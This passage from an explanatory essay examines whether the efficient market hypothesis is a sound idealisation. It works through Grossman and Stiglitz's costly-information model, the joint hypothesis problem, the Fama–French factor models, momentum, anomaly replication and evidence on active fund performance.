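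Another view is that models help us understand the world only through their true parts, and that the false parts just make reasoning easier. On this view, we understand the firm's value in the debt example because investors really can borrow on their own account and interest really is deductible, and believing that taxes are zero doesn't help us understand it. Robert Batterman and Collin Rice argue instead that some models explain because they leave out the details of particular systems, and so show why very different systems behave alike. But Batterman and Rice also require a correct account of why those details are irrelevant.

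James Nguyen's position, as Aydinonat reports it, seems the most sensible. A falsehood can be essential to finding an explanation without being part of it. The comparison in the table required the untaxed firm, but the tax alone explains the extra 10 million dollars.

### What the efficient market hypothesis would have to show

The obvious mechanism for the efficient market hypothesis is competition among traders, who buy what their information suggests is too cheap and sell what it suggests is too expensive. To defend the hypothesis as an isolation in Mäki's sense, Fama would have to show that this mechanism operates in real markets and that his three conditions only exclude disturbances. Free trading is a good candidate for a condition that only does this, since trading costs reduce how much people trade on a pricing error without reversing the direction they push the price. Agreement on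 what information implies is a poor candidate if it means agreement on the correct implications, because a model whose investors all interpret information correctly from the start cannot show that competition corrects their mistakes.

Cartwright's standard would require evidence that competition has a stable capacity to move prices towards fundamental value, including in markets where many traders copy one another or cannot borrow shares to sell. If the desire for profit sometimes leads people to buy overpriced shares in the hope of reselling them for more, profit-seeking alone does not have that capacity.

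On Sugden's account, Fama could argue that because returns are hard to predict both in the model and in real markets, there is some reason to think the causes are similar. But returns over short periods are also hard to predict in the models that Shiller and Summers described, where prices wander far from fundamental value and return slowly. An argument from similarity has to use a pattern that differs between the two kinds of model. Robustness analysis would give Thaler no reason to reconsider if it varied only trading costs. It would have to vary the disputed assumption, by deriving accurate prices from a model in which many investors misread the news.

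Alexandrova would use the hypothesis only to suggest claims such as "the prices of heavily traded shares adjust to earnings announcements within a day", which researchers would then test one by one. Confirming the claim about announcements would not support the claim that prices are close to fundamental value.

In Hindriks's method, the perfectly efficient market would play the role of the untaxed firm. Economists would replace its assumptions one at a time and use separately measured costs to check whether each departure from efficiency is as large as the replacement implies. The assumption that information is free is a natural place to begin, because Fama himself came to regard the version of the hypothesis that depends on it as surely false.

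## Why a perfectly efficient market cannot exist if information costs money

Adding the cost of information to the efficient market model is harder than adding friction to the sledge model. Suppose a consultant sells an estimate of the drug's chance of approval. If the share price already reflected that estimate, traders could infer it from the price, so none of them would pay for it. But if nobody bought the estimate, it could not have reached the price. If the price did not reflect the estimate at all, the first analyst to buy it could profit at other traders' expense. The price therefore cannot settle at either extreme unless the consultant's fee is too high for anyone.

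In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), Grossman and Stiglitz described a market with "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium". Prices in their model reveal only some of what researchers know, so researchers keep enough of an advantage to cover their costs.

### Traders who pay and traders who watch the price

Traders in the model can hold a safe asset, which we can assume pays no interest, and a risky asset whose payoff u has two parts:

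u = θ + ε

Anyone who pays a cost c learns θ (theta) before trading, but nobody can learn ε (epsilon). For the drug firm, θ might be what a careful study of the trial data would show, and ε the effect of later events. The two parts vary independently, and each follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. We define n as the variance of θ divided by the variance of ε, so if n is 1, research can resolve half the uncertainty.

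All traders have the same aversion to risk, a, and what they would pay to avoid a given gamble does not depend on their wealth. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion. At a price P, a trader who knows θ wants to hold

(θ − P) / (a × variance of ε)

units of the risky asset. She buys more if it is cheap relative to θ, and less if she is cautious or a lot of uncertainty remains.

The other traders see only the price. They know from experience how prices and payoffs are related, so a high price suggests that the informed traders have seen a high θ. But the supply of the asset also varies at random, and the price may be high only because few units are for sale. Because of this random variation, called noise, the other traders cannot infer θ exactly from the price. The share of the variation in θ that they can infer is the squared correlation between the price and θ, ρ², which rises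 as more traders become informed.

We can now work out where the market settles.

1. An informed trader is uncertain only about ε. An uninformed trader is also uncertain about the part of θ that the price does not reveal, so the variance he faces is 1 + n(1 − ρ²) times hers.
2. Grossman and Stiglitz prove that paying is worthwhile if the square root of this ratio is greater than exp(ac), the factor by which the cost reduces a trader's welfare.
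3. If paying is worthwhile, more traders pay, the price reveals more and the advantage of paying shrinks. If it is not, some traders stop paying. The market settles when the two choices are equally attractive.

The condition is therefore exp(ac) = √(1 + n(1 − ρ²)), which rearranges to

1 − ρ² = (exp(2ac) − 1) / n

Let a and n both be 1, and let the unit of money be a thousand dollars. If the information costs 50 dollars, c is 0.05, so exp(0.1) − 1 is 0.105 and ρ² is about 0.895. If it costs 10 dollars, ρ² is about 0.980. The formula applies only while some traders pay for the information and others do not. Above about 347 dollars, nobody pays, and traders can learn nothing about θ from the price.

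Even when ρ² is 0.895, someone who infers θ from the price will typically be wrong by about 324 dollars if θ has a standard deviation of 1,000 dollars (√0.105 × 1,000). The error persists even though the information costs only 50 dollars, because risk limits how much a trader will bet. A trader who learns that θ is 324 dollars higher than the price suggests buys about a third of a unit more, for an expected gain of about 105 dollars. Half of that only compensates her for the extra risk, and the rest barely covers the 50 dollars she paid for the information. With twice the risk aversion, ρ² would be 0.779 at the same cost. Jensen's idea that prices are accurate up to the cost of information is therefore true of a trader's profit, but the error in the price can be several times that cost.

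### When noise or costs disappear

The amount of noise does not appear in the formula. With less noise, each informed trader's purchases are easier to detect in the price, so fewer traders pay for information, and the two effects cancel exactly. The table shows this for the same values of a and n. θ and ε each have a standard deviation of 1,000 dollars, and the supply per trader has a standard deviation of 0.1 units in one column and 0.05 in the other.

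| Cost of information | ρ² | Traders who pay, noise of 0.1 | Traders who pay, noise of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 dollars | 0.508 | 10% | 5% |
| 50 dollars | 0.895 | 29% | 15% |
| 10 dollars | 0.980 | 70% | 35% |
| 5 dollars | 0.990 | 99% | 50% |

If the noise shrinks towards zero while information still costs 50 dollars, ρ² stays at 0.895 and the share of traders who pay falls towards zero. At exactly zero noise, the market has no equilibrium. If anyone paid, all traders could infer θ exactly from the price, so each payer would have been better off keeping her money. If nobody paid, someone would gain by paying.

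An equilibrium still exists if the noise stays at 0.1 and the cost of information falls to zero instead. Once the cost is down to about 5 dollars, every trader buys the information, and the asset's price is the same as if the information were free. The price still does not track θ perfectly, because random variation in supply changes how much risk traders have to bear and therefore the discount they demand.

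Research can also become more precise, so that θ accounts for nearly all the uncertainty. If n rises from 1 to 100 while the total variance and the 50-dollar cost stay the same, ρ² rises to 0.999 and only about 4 per cent of traders pay for research. Trade between informed and uninformed traders shrinks as research becomes more precise, and with perfect research there is again no equilibrium. Because running a market costs money, Grossman and Stiglitz expect the market to close for lack of trade before research becomes perfect.

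### Is perfect efficiency a consistent ideal?

As friction on the hill approaches zero, the sledge's speed approaches the frictionless answer of 14 metres per second. On the 30-degree slope, lowering the coefficient of friction, μ, from 0.05 to 0.01 and then to 0.001 raises the speed from 13.4 metres per second to 13.9 and then to very nearly 14.

Norton uses geometry to show how taking a limit can fail. As a sphere grows, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches zero, but there is no infinitely large sphere with a ratio of zero, because its surface would have to be infinitely far from its centre. In another example, a sphere of radius 1 stretches into an ever longer ellipsoid, and its ratio approaches about 2.36. The limit of these ellipsoids is an infinite cylinder, but the cylinder's ratio is 2, so it describes the long ellipsoids badly.

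Both problems arise in Grossman and Stiglitz's market. As research becomes more precise, ρ² approaches 1, but there is no market with perfect research and a positive cost that could have that value, just as there is no infinite sphere. The case of shrinking noise is more like the ellipsoid. In a market with very little noise, ρ² is 0.895, although one might expect it to be close to 1 because a noiseless price would reveal whatever anyone had paid to learn. Only the case of falling costs resembles the sledge.

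Grossman and Stiglitz concluded that the idea of a perfectly efficient market is inconsistent. Fama's 1970 article had treated free information as sufficient for prices to reflect all available information. Grossman and Stiglitz replied that free information is also necessary, and they called this a reductio ad absurdum because price systems and competitive markets matter only when information is costly.

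Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that it does not require perfectly efficient markets. Cochrane and Moskowitz, in *Efficient Markets and Empirical Finance*, present efficiency as a consequence of competition, relatively free entry and low, but not necessarily zero, information costs. Jensen's version requires prices to be accurate only up to a cost. Grossman and Stiglitz wrote that they wanted to "redefine the Efficient Markets notion, not destroy it", and in their model the price reveals most of the information when that information is cheap or very precise.

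This reply succeeds if the claim is only that prices are close to fully informative. In Norton's terms, it gives up the imaginary market with perfect prices and keeps only the approximation. *Unlocking limits* similarly argues that an idealised model can represent its target accurately if we read the model's features as limits of the target's features.

However, the defender can then no longer draw conclusions from the imaginary market. Prices there are right whether or not anyone does research, so everyone could stop without harm. In Grossman and Stiglitz's market, prices would contain no information about θ if everyone stopped. The imaginary market therefore cannot show how far index funds can grow before prices become less accurate.

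Fund managers' fees raise the same difficulty. *Efficiently inefficient markets for assets and asset management* points out that if share prices were perfectly efficient, investors would get nothing for these fees, so the market for managers would be inefficient. In the paper's model, large investors, who can search cheaply, benefit from looking for a well-informed manager, while small investors should hold passive funds.

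### How far the breakdown depends on the model

Grossman and Stiglitz could not prove their conclusions in general. They worked out an example with constant absolute risk aversion and normal distributions, because they could calculate the prices in it. They also assumed that each trader ignores the effect of her own purchases on the price. Later economists dropped this assumption, as *Revealing information -- or not -- in a social network of traders* (2026) recounts. A trader who realises that a large order will give her information away can place a smaller one. Whether prices then reveal all the traders' information depends on the details of the model.

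Breugem (2026), in *On the Possibility of Informationally Inefficient Markets Without Noise*, keeps the assumption that traders take prices as given but changes their attitude to risk. For example, suppose an asset pays 1 dollar if the regulator approves a drug and nothing otherwise, with even odds before anyone does research. Three equally wealthy groups then study separate evidence. In one case, they put the chance of approval at 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5. The combined evidence also gives 0.8, because the groups at 0.5 have learned nothing. In another case, they put it at 0.985, 0.2 and 0.2. The first group's odds are 64 to 1 in favour, and the other two groups' odds are each 4 to 1 against. Multiplying the three gives odds of 4 to 1 in favour, which is again a chance of 0.8.

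If each group trades on its own evidence and all have the same constant absolute risk aversion, the price is about 61 cents in both cases. Someone who knows how the market works can infer the 0.8 from that price. If the traders instead have logarithmic utility, which makes them take larger risks as they become wealthier, the price is the average of the three beliefs. That is 60 cents in one case and 46 in the other, although the combined evidence is the same. Nobody can reliably infer that evidence from the price, so private research still has value even without noise. Breugem's numerical solutions with three groups indicate that this remains true when traders also learn from the price.

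Constant absolute risk aversion therefore looks like one of Hindriks's tractability assumptions. Grossman and Stiglitz needed it to solve their equations, and the breakdown at zero noise depends on it. The incentive problem they identified is more general, since traders who take prices as given will not pay for information they can already infer from the price.

### Learning from too many clues

In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, traders pay for data but know exactly what it implies. In *Market efficiency in the age of big data*, Martin and Nagel (2022) consider the reverse case, in which data is free but investors have to learn what it means.

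Martin and Nagel's model has N firms, each with J characteristics that everyone can observe. In reality, these might come from company accounts, satellite images or the wording of annual reports. A firm's dividend growth over the next period, which they think of as roughly a decade, depends partly on its characteristics and partly on luck. Investors do not know how much each characteristic matters, so they estimate it from past dividends. Investors are also indifferent to risk and the interest rate is zero, so each price equals the dividend they expect, and patterns in returns cannot be explained as payment for risk.

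Investors learn as well as anyone could. They begin with correct beliefs about how large the effects tend to be. Because a large estimate is often partly luck, they shrink their estimates towards zero. If the characteristics are uncorrelated, and the predictable part of dividend growth varies as much as the unpredictable part, they multiply each estimate by

Nt / (Nt + J)

where t is the number of periods they have observed. With 1,000 firms and four periods, the factor is 0.998 for 10 characteristics and 0.889 for 500. The investors' remaining errors add about 0.25 per cent to the variance of returns with 10 characteristics, and about 11 per cent with 500.

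Suppose investors estimate that firms with a certain characteristic will grow 1 percentage point faster than others, when the true figure is 2. Those firms will tend to do better than their prices implied. An economist who examines the returns afterwards will find that the characteristic predicted them, but investors could not have profited from this at the time, because as far as they knew, their estimate was as likely to be too high as too low.

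With hundreds of characteristics, there are many such errors to find. Martin and Nagel simulated 1,000 firms and applied a standard test of whether returns were predictable. If investors know the true effects, the test should give a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. When investors have instead learned about the effects for four periods and there are more than 500 characteristics, the test finds predictability over 90 per cent of the time. The statistics are sound, since returns were predictable for anyone who knew the true effects. But an economist who estimates the patterns from one period and trades on them in the next earns nothing on average.

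If the number of firms grows while the number of characteristics stays the same, investors learn almost exactly how the characteristics affect dividends, and the test works as intended. If both numbers grow in proportion, the probability that the test indicates predictability approaches 100 per cent. So a large market need not resemble one whose investors know everything about how dividends are determined.

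Martin and Nagel also tried to predict the returns of American shares from 238 measures of each share's own past returns. Using data from the whole period from 1971 to 2019, they found several well-known patterns, including momentum, the tendency of shares that have done well over the past year to keep doing well. They then predicted each month's returns using only the previous 20 years of data. The patterns were generally much weaker in this test, and in recent years they had almost no predictive value. Some predicted returns in earlier decades, perhaps because investors then could not process price histories as effectively.

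Learning can explain a pattern that economists see only in hindsight. If trading on it is still profitable after investors have had the data to find it, investors are either being paid for risk or making a mistake.

Da, Nagel and Xiu (2024), in *The Statistical Limit of Arbitrage*, estimated how much traders lose by not knowing which shares are mispriced. They measured performance by the Sharpe ratio, which divides a strategy's average return above the safe rate by the variability of that return. In data on American shares from 1965 to 2020, the best strategy based on past data had a ratio below 0.7. For individual shares, a trader who knew every pricing error would have had an average ratio above 4.8. Only 7.58 per cent of the estimated errors were more than two standard errors from zero, compared with the roughly 5 per cent expected by chance. Traders may therefore leave much mispricing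 uncorrected because they cannot identify it.

Whether such prices "fully reflect" the available information depends on what the phrase means. Martin and Nagel distinguish a market whose investors know how each characteristic affects dividends from one whose investors learn about those effects as well as the data allows. Investors in their model meet only the second standard. That standard is reasonable because investors can use only the evidence they have, but meeting it does not make prices right.

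## The joint hypothesis problem and the repair of pricing models

Unlike the investors in Martin and Nagel's model, real investors want payment for risk, and economists disagree about how much. When a group of shares has earned unusually high returns, the market may have mispriced them, or economists may have misjudged the return that investors require. Fama calls this the joint hypothesis problem, because any test of market efficiency is also a test of a pricing model.

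The inference behind such a test is short:

1. Prices fully reflect available information.
2. Investors require the expected returns that a certain pricing model assigns to each share.
3. Average returns will therefore match the model, apart from luck.

If average returns do not match the model, and chance does not explain the difference, then at least one of the two premises, market efficiency or the pricing model, is false, but logic alone cannot settle which. In an interview for the Hoover Institution (2025), Fama called this an "unsolvable dilemma". He also told Clement (2007), in *Interview with Eugene Fama*, that most pricing models assume everyone has all the relevant information, so economists cannot test the models without assuming efficiency. Even the word "anomaly" is loaded, according to Institutional Investor's *The Great Divide over Market Efficiency*, because a return is anomalous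 only relative to efficiency and some pricing model taken together.

The physicist Pierre Duhem made the general point in 1906, and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended it in 1951. According to the Duhem–Quine thesis, scientists test hypotheses in bundles, and a failed prediction shows only that something in the bundle is false. In the early nineteenth century, for example, Uranus strayed from the path that astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory and the pull of the known planets. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and proposed that an unknown planet was also pulling on Uranus. He calculated where it would have to be, and in 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune close to that spot. Le Verrier later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain oddities in Mercury's orbit. Nobody found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained the orbit by replacing Newton's theory.

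Until such evidence arrives, people will blame whichever hypothesis they trusted less. Suppose an economist puts the chance that the market is efficient at 90 per cent and the chance that the pricing model is right at 50 per cent. She treats the two as independent and thinks returns will match the model only if both hold. If returns don't match, she should lower her figures to 82 per cent for efficiency and 9 per cent for the model. A colleague who started with the two figures reversed should end up with 9 per cent for efficiency and 82 per cent for the model, so they would disagree more than they did before seeing the evidence.

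When returns contradict the capital asset pricing model, Thaler tends to doubt that investors are rational, while Fama tends to doubt the model. In the Chicago Booth Review discussion, Thaler said that the model would be true in a world of rational investors, and Fama replied, "No, that's false."

### A 3 per cent excess return

William Sharpe and John Lintner published the capital asset pricing model (CAPM) in 1964 and 1965. Everyone in the model holds some mix of a safe asset and the whole market. People who hold the whole market need not worry much about bad luck at a single firm, because good luck elsewhere tends to offset it. They care about how strongly a share moves with the market, which economists call its beta (β). A share with a beta of 1.2 tends to rise or fall by 1.2 per cent when the market moves by 1 per cent. If r is the return on the safe asset and Rₘ the return on the market,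 the expected return on share i is

E(Rᵢ) = r + βᵢ × [E(Rₘ) − r]

If the safe return is 3 per cent and the market's expected return is 8 per cent, a share with a beta of 1.2 should return 3 + 1.2 × 5 = 9 per cent a year on average. Suppose a group of such shares has returned 12 per cent. Economists call the unexplained 3 per cent alpha.

Investors may have mispriced the shares. If each share pays an average of 12 dollars a year for ever, and 9 per cent is the right return for its risk, it is worth 133 dollars, and people who sell it for 100 are making a mistake. Alternatively, the shares may carry a risk that beta does not measure. Perhaps the firms do worst in recessions, when their shareholders are most likely to lose their jobs, and investors therefore require a return of at least 12 per cent. In that case 100 dollars is the right price. Both explanations imply an average return of 12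 per cent, so average returns cannot show which is correct, however long the record.

The 3 per cent may also be luck. The usual threshold for ruling out chance is an average two standard errors from zero, where the standard error measures how far chance is likely to push an average from its true value. If the unexplained return varies by about 15 percentage points from year to year, an average of 3 per cent takes 100 years of data to reach that threshold. Fama told Clement that even the market's premium of 5 per cent over safe assets takes about 35 years to pass it. On The Joe Walker Podcast, he said that testing a pricing model takes a lifetime of data.

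### From one factor to five

In 1973 Fama and James MacBeth tested the CAPM by estimating, month by month, how returns across shares varied with beta and other characteristics. They then averaged the monthly estimates. Fama (2018), in *Two Pillars of Asset Pricing*, the slides for his Nobel lecture, writes a test of this kind as

Rᵢ = a + a₁βᵢ + a₂MCᵢ + a₃(B/M)ᵢ + eᵢ

MC is the market value of all the firm's shares. B/M is the book-to-market ratio, which is the firm's value in its own accounts divided by that market value. The remaining part of the return is e. If the CAPM is right, a₁ is positive, and a₂ and a₃ are zero.

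The early results mostly favoured the model. In the 1980s, however, several economists found that the stocks of small firms and of firms with high book-to-market ratios had returned more than their betas implied. Fama and Kenneth French put this evidence together in a 1992 article. In his autobiographical essay *My Life in Finance*, Fama says the article contained nothing new. He guesses that readers had dismissed the anomalies one at a time as curiosities that any approximation would miss, and that seeing them all in one place changed their minds.

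Shares with high book-to-market ratios are called value shares, and those with low ratios are called growth shares. The extra return on value shares, known as the value premium, cannot settle the argument about efficiency. If two firms have the same book value and expected payments, the cheaper one has both the higher book-to-market ratio and the higher expected return, whether its price is low because it is riskier or because investors have overlooked it. Ray Ball and Donald Keim had pointed out that any ratio that includes the price will tend to pick out shares whose expected returns the pricing model has got wrong.

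Fama and French proposed a replacement for the CAPM in 1993. Their three-factor model adds the difference between the returns on small and big firms (SMB) and the difference between the returns on value and growth shares (HML):

E(Rᵢ) = r + βᵢ × [E(Rₘ) − r] + sᵢ × E(SMB) + hᵢ × E(HML)

The numbers s and h measure how strongly a share moves with each of the new factors. Suppose the shares that returned 12 per cent have an s of zero and an h of 0.6, and that the value premium is 5 per cent a year. Their expected return is now 3 + 1.2 × 5 + 0.6 × 5 = 12 per cent, so their alpha is zero.

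The model explains the return on some value shares by the return on value shares in general, which looks like a trick. Fama himself calls the two factors "brute force constructs" meant to capture what the CAPM had missed. But the model also implies that value shares move together, which need not have been true. If their low prices came from unrelated pricing mistakes, these would mostly cancel out in a large portfolio. A fund could then buy value shares, bet against growth shares and collect the premium at little risk. Fama and French found that the return on this trade varies about as much as the return on the market. Thaler agrees that the trade is dangerous, and has said that any hedge fund making it would have gone out of business in the late 1990s.

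The variation does not show that the premium is payment for risk, because value shares would also move together if investors' opinions of them rose and fell together. Thaler said he had looked hard for a way in which value shares are riskier than growth shares and found none. He thinks value firms look scary and their shareholders earn a premium for that. Other behavioural economists say that investors overreact to a firm's recent good or bad years. Fama objects that investors would then have to repeat the same mistake generation after generation. He offers a third possibility, that people simply dislike owning shares in struggling companies, and admits that nobody can tell this apart from the risk explanation. Fama called the question "unresolvable", and Thaler largely agreed.

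In 2015 Fama and French added two factors to their three-factor model, based on how profitable firms are and how much they invest. Even the evidence that the model needed repair can depend on the statistical method. *Most Powerful Test with Exact Family-Wise Error Rate Control* (2025) compares several procedures for testing whether the three-factor model leaves the return on the profitability factor unexplained, and only the paper's own procedure indicates that the return is unexplained. Fama told The Joe Walker Podcast that the three- and five-factor models were "kind of ad hoc", because he and French had looked at the data first. He would rather have a two-factor model that worked.

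### Momentum

Neither of these models explains momentum, which Narasimhan Jegadeesh and Sheridan Titman documented in 1993. They found that buying the past year's winners and betting against its losers had earned 1 to 1.5 per cent a month. Cliff Asness, one of Fama's doctoral students, showed him the same pattern and expected him to be angry, but Fama told him that it was in the data and had to be accepted.

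If a momentum premium of even 1 per cent a month is payment for risk, investors must require some 12 percentage points a year more from recent winners than from recent losers. They must also change the return they require from individual shares every few months, as winners become losers. Fama considers these changes too fast for any risk he could put into a pricing model. He calls momentum "one of the embarrassments of market efficiency", and it worries him more than the value premium does.

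He has some defences. Momentum was absent from American data for the 1930s and 1940s and from Japan, so it might be a fluke found because so many people were searching. Exploiting it also requires frequent trading, and the costs may wipe out the profit, in which case it could be consistent with Jensen's version of the hypothesis. Economists can also add a momentum factor to the pricing model, as Mark Carhart did in 1997. That factor makes portfolio managers' results easier to judge, but nobody has explained why investors would require the return. *What Useful Alphas?* (Chen and Welch, 2026) reports a 2026 survey in which academics had more faith in momentum and profitability than in any other known pattern, but regarded neither as compensation for risk.

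### How many of the patterns are real?

Researchers have proposed hundreds of characteristics that supposedly predict returns, and some are bound to be accidents. They usually test a pattern by dividing its average return by its standard error, and count it as real if the resulting t-statistic is above about 2. If researchers try 1,000 useless patterns, around 50 will pass by luck. With a threshold of 3, about three will. In 2016, Campbell Harvey and colleagues recommended the higher threshold for newly claimed factors.

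*On the Boundary of Admission Gates* (2026) summarises two large checks on the published record. In one, McLean and Pontiff (2016) tracked 97 published patterns in later data. Returns were 26 per cent lower after the original study period and 58 per cent lower after publication, so a pattern that had earned 1 per cent a month would have earned 0.74 per cent and then 0.42 per cent. The first drop is probably due largely to luck in the original data, since few investors could have read about the pattern yet. The further drop after publication is what we would expect if investors read the article and traded on it.

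Hou, Xue and Zhang (2020) recalculated 452 anomalies and found that 65 per cent fell short of a t-statistic of 1.96, and 82 per cent fell short of 2.78, a threshold that allows for the number of patterns tried. Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023), by contrast, found that most of the 153 factors they studied replicated and also worked in a new set of data from 93 countries. They used a statistical model in which the evidence on each factor also informs the estimates for the others. The results differ partly because Hou, Xue and Zhang judged each anomaly separately and gave the smallest companies little weight.

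In Chen and Welch's study of about 200 published anomalies, returns vary greatly with company size. The table gives the median anomaly's monthly return before trading costs.

| Period | All shares | Without the smallest companies |
|---|---|---|
| Through 2005 | 0.48% | 0.26% |
| From 2006 | 0.19% | 0.07% |

Even the remaining 0.07 per cent may be luck. If none of the anomalies had worked after 2005, their t-statistics would still have scattered by chance, with a variance of about 1. The actual variance among larger companies was 1.09. After adjusting for luck, Chen and Welch cut the best anomaly's return from 0.66 per cent a month to 0.06 per cent. They believe most of the anomalies were real and that investors have since traded them away. If they are right, the market for larger companies' shares has recently been very efficient, judged by whether anyone can profit from published patterns,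 but it was less efficient when those patterns were still profitable.

The disappearance of a pattern may also be evidence about its cause. Traders who learn of a mispricing will correct it, whereas returns that compensate for a real risk should persist after publication. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, recorded how the original articles on 199 patterns explained them. The articles attributed 18 per cent of the patterns to risk and 59 per cent to mispricing, and left the rest open. After the original periods ended, returns fell by 71 per cent for the patterns attributed to risk and by 42 per cent for the others. Only 36 patterns were in the risk group, so the difference is uncertain, but the fall in that group is clear. Chen and colleagues argue that investors who learned that certain shares were risky would have sold them,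 lowering their prices and raising their future returns, whereas returns actually fell.

Fama has a different explanation. He told the Hoover Institution that the premiums he and French found have become much weaker or gone, and that "maybe we killed it". Perhaps investors who read about small firms and value shares were not afraid to hold them, bought them for the extra return and bid the premiums away. He thinks it will take another 50 years of data to know whether the premiums have gone. If a risk premium can either rise or fall once people learn of it, its fall is at most weak evidence against the risk explanation. But Fama's explanation requires many investors to have been unaware of the premiums, although anyone could have calculated them from published prices and accounts. He would have to add, as Martin and Nagel might, that investors could not have been confident of the pattern until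 they had seen much more data.

### Do the repairs predict new facts?

The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a test of whether a repair to a theory is respectable. A research programme is progressive if its successive theories predict new facts and some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if its theories only accommodate difficulties that have already arisen. The hypothesis of an extra planet passed the test with Uranus, because Galle used it to work out where to point his telescope, but failed with Mercury.

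Fama and French did look for new facts. With James Davis, they extended the American data back to 1927, well before the period in which they had found the size and value patterns, and they also examined other countries. The results were similar. The three-factor model also explained anomalies based on other price ratios, which are closely related to the book-to-market ratio, but it did not explain momentum. As a description of returns, the model had a respectable record when Fama reviewed it in his essay, although the premiums have since weakened.

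The same record gives little support to the idea that the premiums are payment for risk, because patterns can persist in new data without any theory behind them. Chen and colleagues used a computer to form about 29,000 ratios from company accounts and kept those with a t-statistic above 2 in the period a published study had used. In later data, the published patterns kept 53 per cent of their original returns and the mined ones kept 51 per cent. Patterns mined from the letters in companies' ticker symbols, as a comparison, kept none. So company accounts contain information about future returns, but the researchers' explanations hardly helped to find it. Patterns with more rigorous mathematical models kept less of their returns, though only 25 patterns had a model at all.

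A risk explanation would pass Lakatos's test if it identified the risk. Fama and French based theirs on a 1973 model by Robert Merton, in which investors also want protection against changes in their future prospects. To complete the explanation, economists would have to say which changes make value shares perform badly and find those changes in data other than share returns. Fama wrote in the Dimensional essay that he found the proposals so far unconvincing.

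Recent repairs fit returns better. *The Hidden Structure of the Factor Zoo* (2026) builds three synthetic factors from known anomalies and tests them in 152 regressions, one for each anomaly. Without the factors, about three-quarters of the regressions leave a statistically significant average return unexplained. With them, the unexplained returns become statistically insignificant. Three is an impressively small number of factors, and the result comes close to the simpler model Fama wants. But factors built to summarise anomalies do not explain why investors would require such returns.

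Behavioural economists have not done obviously better. Fama's usual challenge to Thaler is "Give me a model of yours that I can criticize." Brav, Heaton and Rosenberg (2001), in *The rational-behavioral debate in financial economics*, argued that neither side offers many testable predictions that become more precise over time. They thought the rational side seemed to have given up on prediction and turned to rationalising price movements afterwards. *QRAFTI* (2026) makes a similar complaint, that pressure to publish encourages researchers to invent theories for random patterns. The comparison with data mining also counts against behavioural theories, since most of the published patterns came with a mispricing explanation.

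### Can anything count against efficiency?

If defenders of the efficient market hypothesis can blame every anomaly on the pricing model, critics may suspect that no evidence could refute the hypothesis. Skrutkowski (2025), in *Infinitely elastic?*, makes this charge about a related claim, that investors can buy or sell any quantity of a share without moving its price unless the trade reveals new information. When studies found that large sales did lower prices, defenders replied that a large sale is itself information, because the seller may know something. The claim then survives whether or not the price moves, which Skrutkowski calls a tautology. He regards later research on efficient markets as degenerating in Lakatos's sense.

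Skrutkowski's formal version of the argument does not work. He writes that the claim, with the defenders' addition, implies both that a large trade leaves the price unchanged and that it changes the price. A claim that implied both would be false, not irrefutable. It would be more accurate to say that the enlarged theory permits either outcome, but even this holds only if its defenders may decide after the event which trades were informative. In 1986 Andrei Shleifer looked at shares that joined the S&P 500, which index funds then have to buy regardless of what they think of the company. Prices rose and stayed up, and Shleifer found no sign in the companies' later credit ratings that joining the index had been good news. Defenders answered that the choice of company might still reveal something, or that joining makes a share cheaper to trade. Both answers can be checked, and Skrutkowski's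 survey of some 20 studies shows that economists have tried, with mixed results.

Skrutkowski's premise is also stronger than anything Fama now defends. When the Hoover Institution asked Fama whether demand for shares is perfectly flat, he said it could not be for the market as a whole, because money pouring into shares will raise their prices and lower their expected returns.

The charge is correct, however, about the hypothesis on its own. Fama concedes in the Dimensional essay that "market efficiency per se is not testable". The same is true of Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration, which predicts nothing until someone specifies the forces. This is not a problem for physicists because they can measure the forces in other ways. Economists have no comparable measure of the risks that investors fear, so they have much more freedom to adjust the pricing model. That freedom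 has limits. Fama refused to declare momentum a risk like any other because the risk would have to change implausibly fast.

Some tests leave little room for adjusting the pricing model because they cover so short a time. A model that is wrong by 3 percentage points a year is wrong by about 0.012 percentage points on a single trading day. If the drug firm's shares jump from 100 to 118 dollars on the day it publishes its trial results, the error accounts for about one cent of the gain. Over five years the same error compounds to about 16 per cent, enough to create or conceal a substantial anomaly. Studies of how fast prices react to announcements are therefore much less exposed to the joint hypothesis problem than studies of returns over several years. But they test only the reaction, and shares that were 30 per cent too expensive before an announcement can react to it correctly and remain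 just as overpriced.

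## How well the model works for investors and for tracking news

In the Chicago Booth Review discussion, Fama and Thaler agreed that savers should "behave as if" markets were efficient, though they disagree about what the value premium means. Fama also thinks the hypothesis does well at predicting how quickly prices react to news. Its defenders are most confident about these two uses.

### What active funds have earned

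Fama's 1970 article used fund managers' results to test whether prices reflect public information, as Cochrane and Moskowitz recount in *Luck versus Skill*. The test has to allow for risk, because a manager can raise a fund's average return without skill by borrowing money and investing it in an index.

According to *Measuring the Managers* (Ganti, 2026), Alfred Cowles examined forecasters' records in 1933 and concluded that even the best were probably the result of chance. In 1968 Michael Jensen, one of Fama's first students, published a study of 115 mutual funds between 1945 and 1964. After expenses, the average fund earned about 1.1 per cent a year less than the capital asset pricing model implied for its risk. Thaler says that researchers have updated this work "a zillion times" and that the result is still approximately true.

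In *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (2010), Fama and French compared each of about 3,000 American funds from 1984 to 2006 with a passive portfolio that had the same exposure to their factors. The money in active funds earned between 0.8 and 1 per cent a year less than the passive portfolios. When they added back the funds' fees and other reported expenses, the difference was close to zero.

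S&P Dow Jones Indices, which earns money from funds that track its indexes, publishes a simpler scorecard twice a year. The newest edition, *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026), reports that 67 per cent of active funds investing in large American companies trailed the S&P 500 in the first half of 2026, down from 79 per cent in 2025. *SPIVA By the Numbers* (Edwards) puts the share at 67 per cent over the three years to the end of 2025 and 89 per cent over the five years to the same date.

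The table covers all active funds in American shares, which the scorecard compares with a broader index, the S&P Composite 1500. The figures for up to ten years come from *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard* (Ganti, Di Gioia and Flaherty), and the 20-year figure comes from *Active Management's Persistent Failure* (Swedroe).

| Years to the end of 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
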